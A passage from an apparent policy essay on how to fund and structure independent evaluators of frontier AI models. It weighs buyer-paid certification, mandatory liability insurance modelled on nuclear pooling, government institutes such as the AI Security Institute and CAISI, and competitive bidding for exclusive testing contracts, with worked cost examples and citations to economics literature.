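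When only buyers can order a test, the certifier earns more if they are in doubt. For example, if a seller asks for 8, a buyer who is 95% sure that the product is good has a 5% chance of overpaying by 6, so a test is worth at most 0.3 to them. A buyer who is only 75% sure would pay up to 1.5. Stahl and Strausz show that the certifier therefore sets its price to keep buyers as unsure as possible about quality. Some buyers don't order a test and learn nothing about the product.

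Their model deliberately leaves out bribery and assumes that the certifier always tells the truth. They note that the seller of a bad product would want to bribe the certifier no matter who ordered the test. Their result therefore addresses a different question from the Gujarat experiment. They also find that buyer-paid certification can be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost.

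The signalling argument applies best to voluntary schemes such as California's. If most good developers obtained a certificate, customers would think less of those without one, but if few applied, the lack of a certificate would mean little. With a compulsory fund, the signal would be unnecessary because every developer covered by the law would be evaluated. The argument also assumes that buyers care about the result, while the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never use it.

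### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the company judging the risk has its own money at stake. Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion and the true chance of a claim is 3% a year. An insurer that trusts a careless report putting the chance at 1% will charge a little over $10 million a year and lose almost $20 million a year on average, so it has good reason to pay for a better test and stop using the careless evaluator. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would also lose money on average.

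Insurance would change who hires the evaluators, but they would still be needed. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't cover catastrophic AI risk today because they have no trusted outside source of information about it. Licensed verifiers may therefore have to come before insurance. Insurance also depends on liability law to discipline developers, since an insurer has nothing to pay if courts don't hold the developer responsible.

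The method fails for the largest disasters because an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, or more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it won't spend more than $1 million a year on removing the risk. Steven Shavell described the general case in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986): people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care to avoid it.

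Many businesses use the same model, so one fault could also lead to thousands of smaller claims in the same week. But insurers normally rely on their clients' losses being unrelated.

Governments have handled a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each site, and a single pool of insurers provides it. If damage exceeds that amount, the operators of all the country's reactors share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

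Catastrophe insurance for nuclear plants ended up with one supplier, so a duty to insure AI might move the concentration from evaluators to insurers. But sharing the cost of accidents gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants. AI developers that had to pay for one another's disasters would have less reason to tolerate lenient evaluations of their rivals.

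### Governments as evaluators

When a public body does the evaluation, the developer neither chooses nor pays its evaluator. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, already work this way. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes in other industries to see which work governments usually do themselves.

Public bodies were most involved where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in concentrated industries. In aviation, they take a large part in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Public bodies also judge the evidence in nuclear cybersecurity, according to Stein and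 colleagues.

They recommend that governments take part directly in the AI tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit companies' procedures and security and run tests that need only ordinary access, under public supervision. This fits the cost argument, since a government laboratory is probably the cheapest place to run tests that require classified information.

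The comparison describes what governments do, but the researchers didn't measure how effective the nine regimes were. They also warn that public bodies are less flexible than private firms. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, although they call the estimate a rough first attempt.

Public evaluators can be captured in a different way, because ministers can change what they study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission that emphasised innovation and American competitiveness. Neither change shows that anyone altered a finding,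 but a private evaluator with several kinds of client would have been harder to redirect.

Governments also want their own country's companies to do well, and they buy AI from them. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be correct, but CAISI's parent department also promotes American exports, so readers have the same reason for caution as when a consulting firm evaluates its business partner.

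Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs might need protection from political shifts, budget cuts and limits on government pay, and that it needn't be part of the government. Cooperation between public institutes could also help. An American institute may be reluctant to criticise an American developer, but a British or Japanese one has less reason to hold back if it can get access to the same model. Under voluntary agreements, however, the developer can refuse to give it access.

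### Bidding for a temporary monopoly

If a single evaluator can do a job most cheaply, a government could invite bids and give a limited-time exclusive contract to the company that offers customers the best terms. Harold Demsetz argued in "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968) that companies can compete for a market even when it has room for only one of them.

In the earlier cost example, one evaluator could test 20 models a year for $3 million, or $150,000 each. Without competition, it might charge $400,000 per model. If several qualified organisations bid for a five-year contract, they would undercut one another until the price was close to $150,000. The government has to award the contract to the bidder that offers the lowest price per model. If it sold the contract to the highest bidder, the winner would charge $400,000 to recover what it had paid.

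In Strausz's model, a certifier that charges only what an inspection costs has no future profit to lose, so it gains by taking a bribe. An exclusive contract also has a final year, in which the evaluator has little to lose if it doesn't expect to win again. The government could deal with both problems by fixing a fee with a reasonable margin, as in Gujarat, and asking organisations to compete on quality. It could also require a deposit, which the evaluator would forfeit if a later check exposed a false report.

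Oliver Williamson raised a practical objection in "Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies" (1976). He described how the company that won the 1970 cable television contract in Oakland, California, ran into delays and unexpectedly high costs, and how the city accepted worse terms because replacing the company would have been slow and expensive. Contracts for testing AI would be at least as hard to write, since nobody knows what tests will be needed in three years.

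The winner would also have an advantage at the next auction, because it would know the developers' systems and own the tests. The government could reduce that advantage by owning the test questions and software and passing them to the next winner. The contract could also reserve a fifth of the testing for the runner-up, which would repeat a random sample of the winner's work. That would make false reports easier to detect and keep a second qualified bidder in business until the next auction. Bidding would suit tests with high fixed costs, such as those for biological weapons, better than embedded evaluation, where each developer needs its own team anyway.
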